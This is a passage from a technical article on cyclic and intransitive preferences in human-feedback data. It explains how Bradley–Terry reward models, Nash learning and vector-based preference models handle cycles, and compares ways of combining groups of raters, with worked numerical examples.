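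Only 20 of the 200 raters gave a cycle in their own answers. Without them, the majorities are 62%, 66% and 56%, so the pooled cycle does not depend on those raters. But the three totals for all 200 raters would be the same if 110 had given the forward cycle, 60 the reverse cycle and only 30 a ranking, so a developer with anonymous labels could not tell the two pools apart.

A rater who gives a cycle once may just have made a mistake, so the developer repeats the questions later in the same session. Suppose that raters contradict themselves on 18% of questions, at a similar rate on all three pairs, which implies an error rate of 10% per answer. At that rate, 200 raters with firm rankings would produce about 18 cycles, close to the 20 observed. If only one of the 20 raters gives the same cycle again, there is no sign of cyclic preferences. If most of them repeated their cycles, they would probably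 be intransitive, though too few to explain the pooled result.

To check whether the rankings last, the developer asks everyone again a week later, and 19% of answers differ from the first ones. This is almost the same rate as within a session, so the raters have different, stable rankings. If they had all drawn new rankings from the same distribution, about 46% of answers would have differed, and the developer would have concluded that the raters had changed their minds.

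| Check | Result in the example | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest majority | Unlikely to be noise | Not significant: collect more labels |
| Cycle sum | 1.89, so differing tastes are possible | Significantly above 2: hard comparisons or cyclic preferences |
| Each rater's answers | 10% cyclic, and the pooled cycle remains without them | Mostly cyclic: intransitive raters or very noisy answers |
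| Repeats in the same session | Cycles rarely recur | The same cycles recur: intransitive raters |
| Repeats a week later | No extra contradictions | Many more contradictions: changes of mind |

Fitting several rankings to anonymous labels cannot replace these checks. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings can predict even a single language model's answers better than one ranking does.

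### What a Bradley–Terry model does with a cycle

Liu and colleagues proved that no reward model can match all the majorities in a cycle, so training has to contradict at least one of them. Which one depends partly on the pairs that the developer happened to label. Pásztor and colleagues point this out for Condorcet's example. The earlier pool in which 45% of raters rank ABC, 35% BCA and 20% CAB shows how large the effect can be:

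| Pairs with labels | Learned ranking |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B |
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |

The raters are the same in every row, yet any of the three responses can come first. With labels on only two pairs, the model fits the data perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal a problem. In the first row, A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The scores therefore imply that A would beat C 88% of the time, but it would actually win only 45% of the time.

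When all three pairs have equally many labels, the fitted model's ranking follows the Borda count. B comes first because it has the highest average share of wins, 57.5% against 55% for A. The model gives B a 52% chance of beating A, although 65% of raters prefer A to B.

The learned scores don't depend on why the cycle exists. They would be the same if every rater wavered between the three rankings in the same proportions, or if the pool included raters with cyclic preferences but the comparison totals were unchanged.

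### Models that can represent a cycle

Some newer methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, replace the single score for each response with a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Nash learning then looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each response, that no other policy beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always picks it, unless the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If there is no Condorcet winner because the preferences form a cycle, the policy has to randomise between responses.

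The general preference model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so if the constant of proportionality is 0.8, the log-odds are 0.69 and each response beats the next with probability two thirds.

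This version cannot represent a fourth response that beats the other three. A response beats only those within the half-circle on one side of it, and no half-circle contains three points spaced 120 degrees apart. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number fails for some cycles. Their own model therefore adds an ordinary score to represent an overall winner and keeps the vector term to represent cycles.

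With three responses, the cyclic part of the decomposition is the average of the log-odds around the cycle. In the 45/35/20 pool, the log-odds are 0.62, 1.39 and 0.20, so the cyclic part is 0.74. Subtracting it from each leaves −0.12, 0.65 and −0.53, which add up to zero, so they fit scores that rank B first, A second and C last.

A large cyclic part can arise even if no individual rater has cyclic preferences. These models learn from a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no record of the rater. Two pools of raters with the same proportion of choices on every pair therefore give the same likelihood, the same trained model and the same expected accuracy on new labels. This holds even if one pool has three groups with different rankings and every rater in the other is intransitive.

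Higher accuracy than Bradley–Terry also has several possible causes. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23% with one small model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. This improvement could come from cyclic preferences, differing tastes, hard comparisons or just a more flexible model.

The experiments on cycles use artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* starts from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers looked for sets of responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. Huang and colleagues also built their synthetic test data from UltraFeedback. Such tests show that a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that human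 labels contain one.

### Choosing a remedy

If noise causes the cycles, the developer needs more labels, not a different kind of model. If the comparisons are hard, labelers need clearer instructions or the option to declare a tie. If people's preferences depend on the situation, or people apply different criteria to different pairs, the developer can record the situation or criterion and give it to the reward model as an input. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting, and that written specifications of what each label rewarded helped prevent this.

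For differing tastes, the natural remedy is a separate reward for each group, which can represent every group's ranking. The developer then has to choose a rule for combining the groups, and the choice matters. In the earlier pool of two noisy groups, two thirds of raters weakly rank ACB and one third firmly rank BCA:

- Following the larger group selects A.
- Averaging the groups' Bradley–Terry scores, weighted by size, selects B, because the smaller group's more consistent answers give it much larger score differences.
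- Putting each group's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and making the less satisfied group as happy as possible selects C.

Here, averaging selects the response that two thirds of raters like least, although it looks neutral. A Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently raters choose as well as how strongly they feel, so careless raters have less influence.

Some developers may prefer to give each group's favourite a share of the answers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that standard training can produce a model that always gives the same response, even if only slightly more than half of raters prefer it. They propose making each response's probability reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise data do not generally reveal those shares, but they set upper limits on them. People who rank A first prefer it to every alternative, so that group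 cannot be larger than A's lowest share in any comparison. In the 45/35/20 pool, the limits are 45%, 35% and 20%. Because they add up to 100%, they must be the true shares.

This calculation assumes that every rater has a ranking. If the same proportions came from identical raters with cyclic preferences, it would still give 45% as the share who rank A first, although nobody does.

The table compares what different methods would do with the 45/35/20 pool, given the same number of labels on each pair and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

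| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| In proportion to first choices | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Nash learning | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Nash learning gives B the lowest probability, although B has the highest Bradley–Terry score and more raters rank B first than C. The method is designed to avoid losing a majority vote to any alternative, not to represent each group fairly, so it is a poor substitute for separate rewards if the raters have different rankings.

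The case for abandoning a scalar reward is stronger if individual raters have cyclic preferences, because even a separate reward for each person would then fail. But a method that handles majority cycles does not solve the problem of individual ones. Pásztor and colleagues train a model to give a first answer and then improve on it, each time choosing a response that the majority prefers to the previous one. If three equal groups form a cycle, a user with a ranking always sees their favourite within three answers, whereas three random draws from the Nash policy include it 70% of the time. A user whose own preferences followed the cycle would prefer each new answer to the previous one, but would be back at the first after three improvements.

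The strength of the cycles also matters, whatever their cause. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes a method that repeatedly moves from one response to another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. The paper proves that when the part of the preferences that scores cannot represent is small, this method and Nash learning both stay close to ordinary reward-based training. The method's first step matches training on each response's average preference over the alternatives, and its second step makes most of the correction for cycles. A developer who finds only weak cycles therefore has little to gain from giving up the scalar reward.
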